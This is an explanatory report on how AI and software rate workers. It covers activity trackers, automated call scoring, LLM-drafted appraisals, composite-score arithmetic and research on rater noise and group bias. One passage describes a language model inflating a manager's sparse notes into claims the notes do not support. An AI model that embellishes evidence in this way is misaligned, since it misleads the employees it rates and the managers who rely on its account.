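# AI Evaluation of Employee and Student Performance: Data, Surveillance and Bias

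## What AI performance evaluation is and how common it has become

AI performance evaluation is the use of software to rate how well people do their jobs or schoolwork. *‘It’s very objective’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one such system at Wonder, an American food company. At least a dozen colleagues rate each employee every six months, and an AI system turns their ratings and written feedback into a performance report. The system then weighs the report against an estimate of how hard the employee would be to replace and recommends whether to promote them. Wonder's founder, Marc Lore, calls this method "very objective".

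Wonder has partly automated the performance appraisal, an organisation's formal judgement of how well a person does their job, usually a rating with written comments. Employers use appraisals to decide pay, promotion and dismissal, so a person can lose their livelihood because of an error. A composite score is one number made by weighting and adding several measures, such as output, attendance and quality. Electronic monitoring is the use of software, cameras, scanners or sensors to record what people do at work or in class.

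An employer can have any of these without the others. A card reader on the office door monitors staff even if nobody looks at the log. Wonder's system, as Lore describes it, relies mostly on colleagues' opinions, not recordings. But the three are often used together. Monitoring supplies the measures, a formula combines them into a number, and a manager or a program treats that number as the appraisal.

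### Three kinds of system

News reports and vendors use "AI" for at least three different things here, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Activity trackers record what a person does and how fast. Some Domino's stores make drivers run an app that uses technology from Drivosity to score each trip from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes a North Texas store that shows these scores on a leaderboard. Managers there write up drivers who score below 85 and eventually lock low scorers out of the Domino's system. Corrin Kearney, a driver at the store, says that drivers lose points for braking hard to avoid a collision. Another Drivosity feature times the walk from the store to the car, the handover to the customer and the walk back. The usual equivalents in offices are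 keystroke loggers and programs that record which applications are open. These tools don't measure whether the customer received the correct order or whether the document was good.

Automated quality scoring is the use of AI to mark work, such as recorded customer calls, or a sample of it against a checklist. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Burger King's "Patty" as a chatbot built into staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you". According to Wilkins's *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (2026), Patty is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on vast amounts of text and can read, write and judge it. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, describes more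 elaborate versions in call centres, where assistants follow the tone, emotion and content of a call and suggest what the worker should say next.

An LLM can also write the appraisal. Sometimes a manager decides on the rating, gives the model notes and edits its draft. In a stronger form, the model reads the evidence and proposes the rating or promotion itself. Wonder's system is close to this stronger form, although Osmonbekov does not specify which type of model the company uses. Managers there can overrule the recommendation if they argue convincingly that it missed something. Lore says this happens in "a handful of exceptions every period", and that the number is falling as the model improves. It could also be falling because managers have stopped arguing.

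"The AI rated me" can mean that software tracked someone's activity, graded their work or wrote their evaluation. One employer may well use all three in a chain, with a tracker feeding a quality score and an LLM writing up both. A tracking error then reaches the employee as a fluent paragraph, and the person reading it has little reason to suspect a faulty sensor.

### What "bias" can mean

People who say that AI removes bias from appraisals and people who say that it adds bias are often talking about different faults.

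Leniency is the tendency to rate people higher than their performance warrants, as when a manager gives fours to a team that earned threes. Centrality is the tendency to rate most people in the middle of the scale, as when a manager gives threes to both the strongest and weakest performers. Both distort ratings, even when the manager doesn't dislike anyone.

Rater noise is variation in ratings of the same performance that comes from who is rating it. For example, one supervisor might give a recorded call 90 and another might give it 70.

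Group bias is a difference in ratings between groups, such as women and men, that their performance does not explain. A current allegation concerns workers on protected leave, which is time off, for example for illness or a birth, that employers cannot legally hold against them. Twenty-six Meta employees say the company used AI to rank staff before a round of layoffs and that the ranking failed to distinguish approved absence from low productivity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta sued*. Meta says such decisions are "made by people", Tilo (2026) reported in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*.

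A system can reduce one of these faults and worsen another. Suppose that men and women at a firm do equally good work, which merits an average rating of 3.0 out of 5. Their managers give the men an average of 3.8 and the women 3.6, and any two managers typically differ by half a point when rating the same person. The firm then replaces the managers with a program that always gives the same rating for the same record, and its ratings average 3.1 for men and 2.8 for women. The change almost eliminates leniency and rater noise, but it widens the gap between men and women from 0.2 to 0.3. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first two improvements even though the wider gap could lead to a lawsuit.

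If the errors of Wonder's dozen raters are independent, averaging their ratings divides the typical error by √12, or about 3.5. But if all twelve mark down the same kind of person by a third of a point, the average is also a third of a point too low, and adding more raters will not help. Lore argues that the system corrects for personal bias and even for discrimination against women and minority employees. It may, but the consistency of its output is not evidence that it does, because a biased system can also produce consistent results.

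The evidence for these systems tends to be strongest on consistency. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) summarises a review of nine studies published between 2019 and 2025. In those studies, AI evaluation was more consistent and reliable and reduced some forms of human subjectivity, but employees did not automatically find it fairer. They cared a good deal about how the system reached its ratings and whether they could question the reasoning.

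### From the stopwatch to the language model

In the 1880s the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing factory workers with a stopwatch. He split each job into small motions, worked out how long each should take, and added these up to get a standard time for the job. Employers could then tie pay to how a worker's output compared with the standard. Modern productivity scores have the same basic structure, in which someone other than the worker defines the task in countable units and the worker is rated against a target. Cost limited the use of time study because an observer had to time the work in person.

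In the call centres of the 1980s and 1990s, the telephone system logged the length of each call and the gaps between calls without a human observer, while supervisors listened to a sample and filled in a form. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, trace today's supply of workplace data to the same period, when personal computers spread through offices. According to Equitable Growth, a group of computer scientists noted in 1986 the growing use of "computerized performance monitoring and control systems" and the controversy around them. Advocates said the systems measured productivity more accurately and gave organisations more control, while detractors expected stress, speed-ups and less satisfied workers. Early studies gave some support to both sides, finding that managers liked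 the control and workers reported more stress.

When the COVID-19 pandemic sent office staff home, many employers bought software to monitor them. In 2022 *The New York Times* found that eight of the ten largest private employers were tracking workers' productivity. The consultancy Gartner estimated that the number of large businesses with monitoring tools had doubled since the pandemic began, to about 60 per cent of them. The scores these tools produced were mostly counts, such as active minutes or items scanned. LLMs, which became widely used after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, expanded what software could score, because a program could now evaluate a transcript or a page of feedback. Patty and Wonder's promotion system both became publicly known in 2026.

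### How common it is now

The official surveys mostly measure algorithmic management, which is broader than AI evaluation. It means software that does all or part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating people, whether or not the software contains any AI. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, asked managers about it. It first published the results in February 2025 in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* and summarised them in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*. The best American sources on what workers report are Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) and the American Job Quality Study, whose findings appear in Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed the whole European Union by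 telephone. The only data on managers who use AI to write reviews comes from commercial polls, such as a survey by the company Headway that was reported in TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*.

| Respondents | Date | What they reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | Published February 2025 | Their firm has software for evaluating workers: US 90%; France, Germany, Italy and Spain 35% on average; Japan 11% | OECD |
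| 1,273 US workers | July 2024 | Regular electronic monitoring of their productivity: 37% | Equitable Growth |
| Over 18,000 working US adults | January–February 2025 | Technology monitors their work performance: 42% yes, 40% no, 17% unsure | Gallup |
| 70,316 people in all 27 EU states | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Digital monitoring of working hours: 37%; of entry and exit: 36% | Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues |
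| 1,000 managers | Reported October 2026 | Have used AI to write feedback or prepare a review: 33% | TechRadar |

The 90 per cent figure for the United States is the one most likely to mislead, because the OECD counted a firm as having evaluation software if it had a tool to set targets, reward good work, sanction poor work or keep a performance leaderboard. A fairly simple sales dashboard could qualify, and the tool may not cover every employee. But the definition can't explain such a large difference between countries, because managers in all of them were given the same one. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools on the OECD's list, while most Japanese firms with any tool used only one type. Across all six countries, firms were more likely to have software for rewarding good performance (23 per cent) than for sanctioning poor performance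 (14 per cent).

The managers in the United States commonly believed that the tools reduced bias in decisions, whereas those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. The OECD recorded only the managers' impressions of "bias" in general, so it is unclear which kind they had in mind.

American workers report much less monitoring than the managers' figure suggests, at 37 and 42 per cent in the two worker surveys. Both figures may be too low, because employers in most of the country need not tell workers about monitoring, and one in six of Gallup's respondents did not know. When the question includes cameras, location tracking and device monitoring, the share in Equitable Growth's 2024 survey rises to 68 per cent. That share was 88 per cent in organisations with at least 1,000 workers and 43 per cent in those with fewer than ten. It was 82 per cent among Black workers,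 73 per cent among Hispanic workers and 65 per cent among White workers. The report attributes these racial differences to the occupations and industries in which people work.

In the EU, software that records workers' activity is far more common than software that evaluates their performance. Besides the time-keeping in the table, 14 per cent of workers are monitored by camera. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 12 per cent say their employer monitors their calls or emails. Algorithmic evaluation, in which a system automatically benchmarks or rewards workers, is rarer and is most common in finance, retail, hospitality and information technology. Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) places 9 per cent of workers in a group subject to both algorithmic evaluation and monitoring of their computer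 use, calls or online activity. Another 2 per cent are subject to every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management, so roughly one EU worker in nine is both digitally monitored and evaluated by software. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which draws on a separate 2024 survey by the EU's agency for working conditions, describes algorithmic management as "still limited overall", though it already affects performance monitoring in certain sectors.

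The figures are weakest for the newest kind of system, programs that write appraisals. None of the fifteen tools on the OECD's list does this. In a similar survey a year before Headway's, 41 per cent of managers said they had used AI to draft or revise a review. Headway's figure of 33 per cent is lower, but the two questions were worded differently, and a real decline would be surprising while AI use at work was growing. Neither figure separates managers who wanted help with a sentence from those who used AI to decide the rating.

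## What data are collected and how they become a score

Many of the records used in AI ratings are created for other purposes. Warehouse workers scan items to keep the stock list current, support agents write tickets so that a colleague can take over a case, and employees log in so that outsiders can't use the network. An employer that already holds these records can use them to rate people at little extra cost. But because the records were not designed to measure performance, they capture only part of the job. Employers mostly use records of how much people produce, when they are at work, and how good their work is.

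### Productivity

Handheld scanners produce some of the most detailed records of output. In 2019 inspectors from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, visited two Amazon warehouses where every worker carried one. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), each scan created a record, and Amazon turned the records into indicators of each person's quality, productivity and inactivity. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items in the past hour and any interruptions, according to a legal commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. After ten minutes without a scan, the software logged "idle time" and showed it as a blue bar on the supervisor's dashboard. If idle time accumulated, or if performance fell by more than 10 per cent from one week to the next, Amazon sent the worker an "awareness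 letter" to discuss retraining. The CNIL later fined the company €32 million, and Amazon said it would raise the idle threshold to 30 minutes.

The scanners could fully track only what Amazon called direct tasks, such as shelving, picking and packing. Moving bins, looking for process errors and training new colleagues were "indirect" tasks. A picker who spends 15 minutes helping a struggling newcomer is doing useful work, but the scanner probably records only a gap unless a supervisor reassigns the picker first. Amazon told the regulator that idle time typically meant a technical fault, a worker who needed support or an unauthorised break. These call for a repair, training and perhaps a reprimand, respectively, but all three appear as the same blue bar.

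Counts of closed support tickets or processed claims have a different weakness because cases vary in difficulty. Thirty password resets look like more work than ten disputed insurance claims, even if the claims take longer. Employers can correct for this by giving each type of case an expected time, much as Taylor did for factory motions, but someone has to estimate those times. A count of closed tickets also includes tickets from customers who gave up or who will return with the same problem.

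Many office jobs have no natural unit of output, and there employers often fall back on keyboard and mouse activity. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, explains its method in Hubstaff's *Idle Time vs. Unproductive Time*. The program splits the day into ten-minute blocks and calculates

activity = active seconds ÷ 600.

In Hubstaff's own example, a programmer who is active for 400 of 600 seconds scores about 67 per cent, while an account executive who spends the same period on a call and types a few notes is active for 60 seconds and scores 10 per cent. Hubstaff warns managers not to compare the two or set a target, because reading, research and meetings all look like inactivity. *Activity & tracking*, a Hubstaff support page, contradicts this warning by telling customers that activity levels show "exactly how productive you or your team are".

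The definition of "activity" varies between products. Monitask's *How activity levels are calculated?* defines the activity level as the share of ten-second periods in which the person touched the keyboard or mouse. Under the published formulas, someone who taps one key every ten seconds would score 100 per cent with Monitask and 10 per cent with Hubstaff.

Application trackers record which programs and websites a person uses and for how long. Someone then has to classify each one as productive or unproductive, which depends on the person's job. Hubstaff's guide gives the examples of a recruiter who spends hours on LinkedIn and a video editor who spends hours on YouTube. A good list for each role solves this problem, but the tracker still doesn't measure the quality of the work.

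The newest productivity measure is how much employees use AI. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes an unofficial leaderboard that ranked Meta's more than 85,000 staff by tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost the company over $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard's creator took it down in April 2026, but Meta also has an official token dashboard for its software engineers. UC Today's *KPMG Introduces Employee AI Tracking to Move From Adoption to Productivity* reports that Disney tracks how often employees use AI and how many tokens they generate. Amazon employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb a leaderboard there, one of them after managers complained of too little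 AI use. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in their reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported that several worried that managers were watching it anyway.

Researchers can rarely check what such a count contains. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could in *When Less Is More*, because they had the text of every query that staff at a large medical-device company in China sent to its in-house AI assistant. In spring 2025 the company ordered about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine repeat offenders about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. The order did get people to try the tool, but 12 per cent of those who used it sent exactly 200 queries, 95 per cent sent no more than 220, and 31 per cent of all queries either repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work.

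The company then halved the target. Its branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the old and new targets in the same month. The lower target cut the number of queries by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about nine-tenths of the drop. A manager who saw a total of 200 under the old target learned mainly that the employee knew about the target. Sales staff, the only group with individual results, sold 7 per cent more under the lower target.

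### Attendance

Attendance data are factual in a narrow sense. A badge reader records that a card opened a door at 8:58, and a log-in record shows when an account connected and disconnected. Vehicles, phones and scanners add location data. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* quotes an anonymous Reddit user who wrote that managers of US mail carriers track them by GPS in real time and question them about toilet breaks.

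Problems arise when an employer treats presence as a measure of work. If two colleagues enter on one badge swipe, the system records only one entry, and someone working at home leaves no entry at all. A laptop can stay logged in all afternoon with nobody using it, and an engineer who is at a customer's site may appear to have gone home. GPS can show that a delivery van stopped outside a block of flats for twelve minutes, but not that a broken lift delayed the driver.

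Leave records matter more than any of these, because they explain why a person was away. Employers often keep the dates and type of leave in a personnel database, separate from the output database, which has no entries for those days. Whoever joins the two has to decide how to treat the empty days. If the software skips them, the employee's rating covers only the days they worked. If it fills them with zeros, the employee appears to have come in and achieved nothing. Adding up the quarter's cases has the same effect as filling in zeros, even if nobody intends it. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that the employees suing Meta over their layoffs make a similar allegation about scores that people on leave "by design" cannot accumulate. Meta says the claims lack merit.

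A lighter workload is harder to account for in a score than an absence. An employee on a phased return after an illness may come in every day but do half the usual number of cases. The leave record then has no dates to exclude, so the employee looks slow unless someone has also recorded the agreed reduction.

### Quality

The usual measures of quality are error rates, customer ratings and, increasingly, marks from an AI system.

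An error rate counts only the errors that someone finds, so a team whose work is inspected more will appear to make more mistakes. Some employers save money on inspection by using a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want to know. Wolters Kluwer reports that Amazon's French warehouses monitored 43 quality indicators through workers' scanners. One of them, the "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error whenever a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon reasoned that anyone shelving that fast was likely to put something in the wrong place or cause an accident. That may well be true on average, but the indicator could still record errors against a quick worker who shelved everything correctly. Amazon told the CNIL that it would stop using the indicator.

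Customer ratings have the advantage of coming from the people the work is for. However, only some customers reply, and those who do may be rating the price, the queue or the refund policy rather than the agent's work. The averages are also unstable when there are few replies. If an agent gets ten ratings on a five-point scale, one customer who gives 1 instead of 5 lowers the average by 0.4.

With AI scoring, managers no longer have to judge staff from a small sample of their work. *AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?* (Sweeney, 2026) describes this change at Tailor Brands, a company that helps people start businesses. Managers there used to read a portion of each support agent's tickets. AI now scores every ticket every day, and managers typically look at each agent's highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This should catch large scoring errors, but a ticket that deserved 90 and received 70 will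 probably sit in the middle of the list, where no manager looks at it.

### How software scores a call

Call centres have gone furthest with automated quality scoring, partly because they already record calls and have checklists. Human evaluators typically hear less than 5 per cent of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). Amazon Web Services, which sells call-centre software called Amazon Connect, gives five evaluations per agent per month as an example of a company's policy in *Amazon Connect now provides metrics on completion of agent performance evaluations* (2025). For an agent who takes 40 calls a day and works 20 days a month, that would be 5 calls out of 800, or about 0.6 per cent.

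Automated scoring begins when speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that shows who said what. In the usual design, an LLM reads only this text, so sarcasm, a warm tone and a long sigh are lost unless a separate program analyses the sound. If the software mistranscribes an agent with an unfamiliar accent, the LLM cannot check the audio for what the agent actually said.

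The employer supplies the checklist, which typically asks whether the agent greeted the customer and acknowledged the customer's concern. Small choices of wording can change people's marks. AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)* tells managers to put a phrase in quotation marks only if they want those exact words. If "Have a nice day" is in quotation marks, an agent who says "Have a nice afternoon" fails the question. AWS also recommends spelling out the criteria, for example that checking a customer's identity means asking for a membership ID and a postal code.

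AWS recommends against using the tool for highly subjective questions, such as "Was the agent attentive during the call?", and for anything that requires a check in another system, such as the customer's account. This advice is sensible because the software would answer such questions badly. But attentiveness may be what the customer cared about most, and whether the agent gave the right balance can only be checked in the account. A form that follows the advice will tend to favour questions about greetings, disclosures and set procedures.

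The LLM then answers the questions. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI, a call-centre software company, tested this kind of scoring for bias and published their instructions to the model. The model must list the evidence in the transcript for each part of a question, combine it into a rationale, give its confidence from 0 to 100 and then answer yes or no. A stricter version of the instructions requires the model to answer "no" whenever the transcript contains no explicit evidence. If the microphone misses an agent's greeting, the model must then answer that the agent did not greet the customer.

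A "no" with a confidence score of 95 means the model rated it almost certain that the agent failed the question, but people can easily mistake the score for a mark of 95 per cent. If an LLM simply writes the number down, the score isn't a measured probability either. It is mainly useful for deciding which answers need a second look.

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested how well this sorting works on real calls at Dialpad, a business-phone company. It compared 13 LLMs with nine decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and attach a probability to each. On yes/no questions about service quality and required procedures, the strongest models got 86 to 88 per cent right. At 87 per cent, a ten-question form contains 1.3 wrong answers on average. Three of the decision models were right 91 to 96 per cent of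 the time when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90 per cent. An employer could therefore accept the confident answers and send the others to a person or a stronger model, though some confident answers would still be wrong.

The system also writes coaching notes alongside the yes/no answers. Observe.AI's researchers gave the model separate instructions for strengths and for weaknesses, each with its own score from 0 to 100. The advice in a sample note on weaknesses, which has a score of 72, is to show more empathy when customers complain, use fewer scripted phrases and explain the next steps more clearly. The instruction on weaknesses is to give specific areas "where improvement is needed", so a model that follows it will tend to find some even in a very good call.

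The last step is the total. AWS's *How point-based scoring is calculated in Connect Customer* gives the formula:

score = (points earned ÷ maximum base points) × 100.

AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026) gives an example in which resolving the problem is worth 40 points, compliance 20 and a proper greeting 10. Under this scheme, an agent who does everything except greet the customer would earn 60 of the 70 points, or 86 per cent. An agent who greets the customer and complies but leaves the problem unsolved would get 43 per cent. Managers can also add bonus questions, which count towards the points earned but not the maximum, and AWS shows one form on which an agent scores 125 per cent.

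They can also make an answer an automatic fail, which sets the points for a section or the whole form to zero. If missing the compliance step is an automatic fail for the whole form, an agent who greets the customer and solves the problem gets 0 instead of 71 per cent. The software applies the rule whether the agent left out a legally required warning to a borrower, where a zero could be reasonable, or forgot a slogan, where it would be absurd.

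Since December 2024, managers have been able to have the software fill in and submit evaluations for any or all of an agent's calls without anyone checking them first, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024). AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces new criteria to automatically select relevant contacts* (2025) describes forms in which the software fills in some answers from metrics on call avoidance and handling efficiency, rather than from the conversation. An excellent call can then lose marks for "quality" because it was slow, and lose more when the employer counts speed separately as productivity.

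### How a language model drafts a review

Written appraisals require a simpler process. The manager, or a tool with access to the company's systems, gathers the manager's notes on the employee, the goals set at the start of the year, colleagues' feedback, and sometimes messages, tickets or documents. If there is too much material, a search step selects passages that seem relevant. The model receives the material or selected passages with instructions on the rating scale, headings and tone. It then writes text that fits what it received and resembles other performance reviews, and the manager edits the result.

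The model has to turn a few notes into several paragraphs, so it adds material that isn't in the notes. In an invented example, a manager types "Hit sales goal. Two late reports. Clients like her." The model might write that she "consistently exceeded expectations, built strong client relationships and would benefit from improving her time management". This turns meeting a goal into exceeding it and treats two late reports as a trait. A careful manager would correct both errors, but one with many reviews due soon might not.

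The order in which the rating and the text are produced also matters. If the manager enters a 4 out of 5 and asks for a review to match, the model will select evidence that supports a 4, and the review will read as if that evidence had led to the rating. If the model reads the material first and then proposes the rating, as Wonder's system appears to do with colleagues' feedback, the rating depends on what that material includes.

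Tiffany Keller Hansbrough, who studies leadership at Binghamton University, told Sweeney that AI should not write comments on performance because "AI didn't see the performance". She would let it analyse data and improve the tone of a manager's written feedback. A busy manager may not have seen much of the performance either, and a model given six months of tickets can process more of the written work than most managers could read, but it is limited to what someone wrote down. An employee who settles problems in person leaves fewer records than one who settles them in long message threads. If an employee was on leave for two months, a model without the leave record could describe the missing messages as declining engagement.

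### From several measures to one number

AI may have produced the quality mark, but a spreadsheet can calculate the composite score, and an employer could have done the same arithmetic in 1985.

Cases, days and checklist marks come in different units, so the employer first has to put them on a common scale. The simplest way is to express each as a percentage of a target. If nearly everyone's attendance then lies between 95 and 100, an attendance weight of 20 per cent can separate two people by at most one point. If quality scores run from 60 to 95, a weight of 30 per cent can separate them by 10.5 points. Quality then has about ten times as much effect as attendance on who ranks higher, although its weight is only one and a half times as large.

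Statisticians often standardise instead. They subtract the group's average from each person's result and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the results are. Every measure then has the same spread, so each affects the final score roughly in proportion to its weight. But standardising can exaggerate trivial differences. If the standard deviation of attendance is one day, someone who missed two days more than average gets −2, the same as someone whose work quality is two standard deviations below average.

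With everything on a scale from 0 to 100, the composite score is

S = w1·P + w2·A + w3·Q,

where P is productivity, A is attendance and Q is quality. The weights w1, w2 and w3 add up to 1.

In an invented example, Nadia and Tom handle insurance claims for an employer that uses weights of 0.5 for productivity, 0.2 for attendance and 0.3 for quality. The quarter has 60 working days and the target is 1,800 cases. Both close 30 cases on every day they work, but Nadia takes 20 days of leave. Her quality mark is 90 and Tom's is 80.

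| Method | Person | P | A | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly totals | Nadia | 66.7 | 66.7 | 90 | 73.7 |
| Quarterly totals | Tom | 100 | 100 | 80 | 94 |
| Days worked only | Nadia | 100 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| Days worked only | Tom | 100 | 100 | 80 | 94 |

Nadia has closed 1,200 cases this quarter and is 20 points behind Tom when the employer compares quarterly totals. The same work puts her three points ahead if the employer counts only the days they worked.

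Excusing the leave only in the attendance measure isn't enough, because most of the penalty comes through productivity. With A at 100 and P still at 66.7, Nadia scores 80.3, well behind Tom. The employer has to correct every measure that grows with time at work, which can include sales, tokens and positive customer comments as well as cases.

Farah and Carl, also invented, both have full attendance. Farah is fast, with 100 for productivity and 60 for quality. Carl is careful, with 80 for productivity and 95 for quality.

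| Weights (P, A, Q) | Farah | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 88 | 88.5 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 92 | 87 |

Farah leads by 20 points on productivity and Carl by 35 on quality, so Farah ranks higher whenever the weight on productivity is more than 1.75 times the weight on quality. Raising the productivity weight from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowering the quality weight from 0.30 to 0.29 puts her ahead by 0.05 points. There is no mistake to correct here, because which of them is the better employee depends on what the employer needs. A firm that sells cheap travel insurance might prefer Farah, and a firm that decides disability claims should probably prefer Carl.

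No amount of data about Farah and Carl can settle that. In its announcement, AWS tells customers that managers decide "what counts, how much it counts, and what earns extra credit". An employer can ask software to estimate the weights from past appraisals or promotions, but someone still has to judge whether those decisions are worth copying. If earlier managers cared mostly about speed, the estimated weights will favour speed too.

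After adding up the scores, many employers compare each person with their peers. The choice of peers can matter as much as the weights, since an agent on the night shift may look slow beside colleagues who get easy daytime calls. Ranking then discards the size of the gaps between scores, so Carl and Farah, who are half a point apart, come first and second just as they would if they were 30 points apart. If the employer automatically marks the bottom tenth as poor performers, a team of ten will always have one, even when all ten beat their targets.

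A fixed cut-off avoids this problem, because everyone can pass it. The North Texas Domino's store uses one when it writes up drivers who score below 85. But a driver who scores 84.9 is written up and one who scores 85.1 is not, even though few of these measures are accurate to a fifth of a point. Suppose that Carl's quality mark of 95 comes from 40 checklist answers, 38 of them "yes", and that the software wrongly changes one "yes" to a "no". His quality mark falls to 92.5 and his composite score to 87.75. He is now behind Farah, and he loses his bonus if the employer pays one only to people who score at least 88.

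## The case that AI rates people more fairly than managers do

Supporters of AI ratings point out that a manager sees only a small part of what each employee does, has favourites, and has to go on working with the people they rate. Another team's manager may also have different standards. Software can apply the same checklist to every call or ticket, and it has no personal ties to the employees it rates.

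Supporters can add that software is easier to correct than managers' judgement. If a formula undervalues the work of part-time staff, the employer can find the error by testing the formula and fix it once for everybody. Finding the same error in the judgement of 500 managers is much harder, and telling them about it may not change how they rate.

Researchers have studied managers' ratings for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They have found strong evidence for some of these faults and surprisingly mixed evidence for others.

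### Managers avoid low ratings

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, collected rating distributions from earlier studies of firms with five-point scales. Managers very rarely used the two lowest ratings. The most common rating was either the middle one or the one above it, and many more employees were rated above the middle than below it. In Castilla's *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (2008), about 72 per cent of the 2003 ratings at ServiCo, a large American service company, were in the top two of five categories.

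Such figures don't prove leniency on their own. A company that hires carefully and dismisses its worst performers may have few of them left, and "meets expectations" is a fair description of most people in most jobs. To show that a rating is too high, a researcher needs to know how well the person did. Kusterer and Sliwka (2024) had this information in an experiment that Rilke and Sliwka later reused. Online workers completed well-defined tasks, and other people rated them from imperfect but objective signals of their performance. The raters were substantially too generous when they knew their ratings decided the workers' bonuses.

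A manager who gives everyone a 4 is kind to the weakest members of the team but disadvantages the strongest, whose 4 now means less. The ratings are then little help in deciding whom to promote or lay off. Software could fix this if it gave low scores to people who had earned them and managers didn't ignore those scores.

### How much of a rating comes from the rater

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) examined rater noise in two data sets, of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager received ratings on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also rated themselves. Having several raters per person lets researchers estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the person's performance and how much from the habits of individual raters.

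The raters' habits accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in ratings in one data set and 53 per cent in the other. The managers' performance accounted for 21 and 25 per cent, and random error for 11 and 18 per cent. If performance explains 21 per cent of the variation, the correlation between a single rating and performance is √0.21, or about 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

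Estimates of the rater effect depend a good deal on the method. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues list earlier estimates from 25 to 62 per cent in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, and warn that the statistical method behind the 62 per cent figure can produce misleading results. In their own data on 392 managers at a British manufacturer, the rater's role, such as boss, colleague or subordinate, mattered much more than the individual rater. After they combined the answers to individual questions into broader scores, differences between roles accounted for about 53 per cent of the variation, the manager's general performance for 27 per cent, and individual raters' differing views of the same manager for about 8 per cent.

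People in different roles see different parts of an employee's performance. A boss may see that a manager meets every budget, while her staff see that she shouts at them, and both can be right. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that differences between roles may reflect alternative and perhaps equally valid perspectives on performance. An AI program that replaced their separate ratings with a single score would end the disagreement, but it might do so by discarding what the staff know.

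Where the disagreement is noise, an employer can reduce it without AI by averaging more people's ratings, as Wonder does. With 12 raters whose errors were independent, the share of the variation due to performance would rise from 21 to about 76 per cent. But 12 people's time is expensive. Software's main advantage here may be that it can rate consistently, costs less and can cover far more of the work.

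### What a gap between groups can prove

Group bias is harder to establish than noise. McKay and McDaniel, in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, combined 97 studies of Black and White employees who worked in the same organisations. White employees scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of White employees scored above the average Black employee.

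Biased raters could produce this gap, but so could anything that affects the work before the rater sees it. Some of the studies covered employers that gave Black and White staff different opportunities to perform, such as police forces that assigned them to areas with different crime rates. If a force sends most of its Black officers to districts where witnesses rarely talk to the police, a supervisor who accurately counts solved cases will rate those officers lower. The unfairness comes from the assignments, and a program that used the same case records would reproduce it.

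Biased raters can also give men and women the same average rating, for example when the women at a firm do better work than the men.

Researchers can look for rater bias by comparing supervisors' ratings with objective measures, such as output counts and absence records. If supervisors create the gap in ratings between racial groups, the gap should be smaller in objective measures. *Fairness in Personnel Selection*, a meta-analysis that compared White employees with all others, found that it was. But Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, found that the gaps between Black and White employees were about as large in objective measures as in ratings, and sometimes larger. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, with positive numbers where White employees scored higher.

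| Meta-analysis | What it measured | Gap in ratings | Gap in objective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fairness in Personnel Selection* | Overall results | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| McKay and McDaniel | All job performance | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Roth and colleagues | Quality of work | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Roth and colleagues | Quantity of work | 0.09 | 0.32 |

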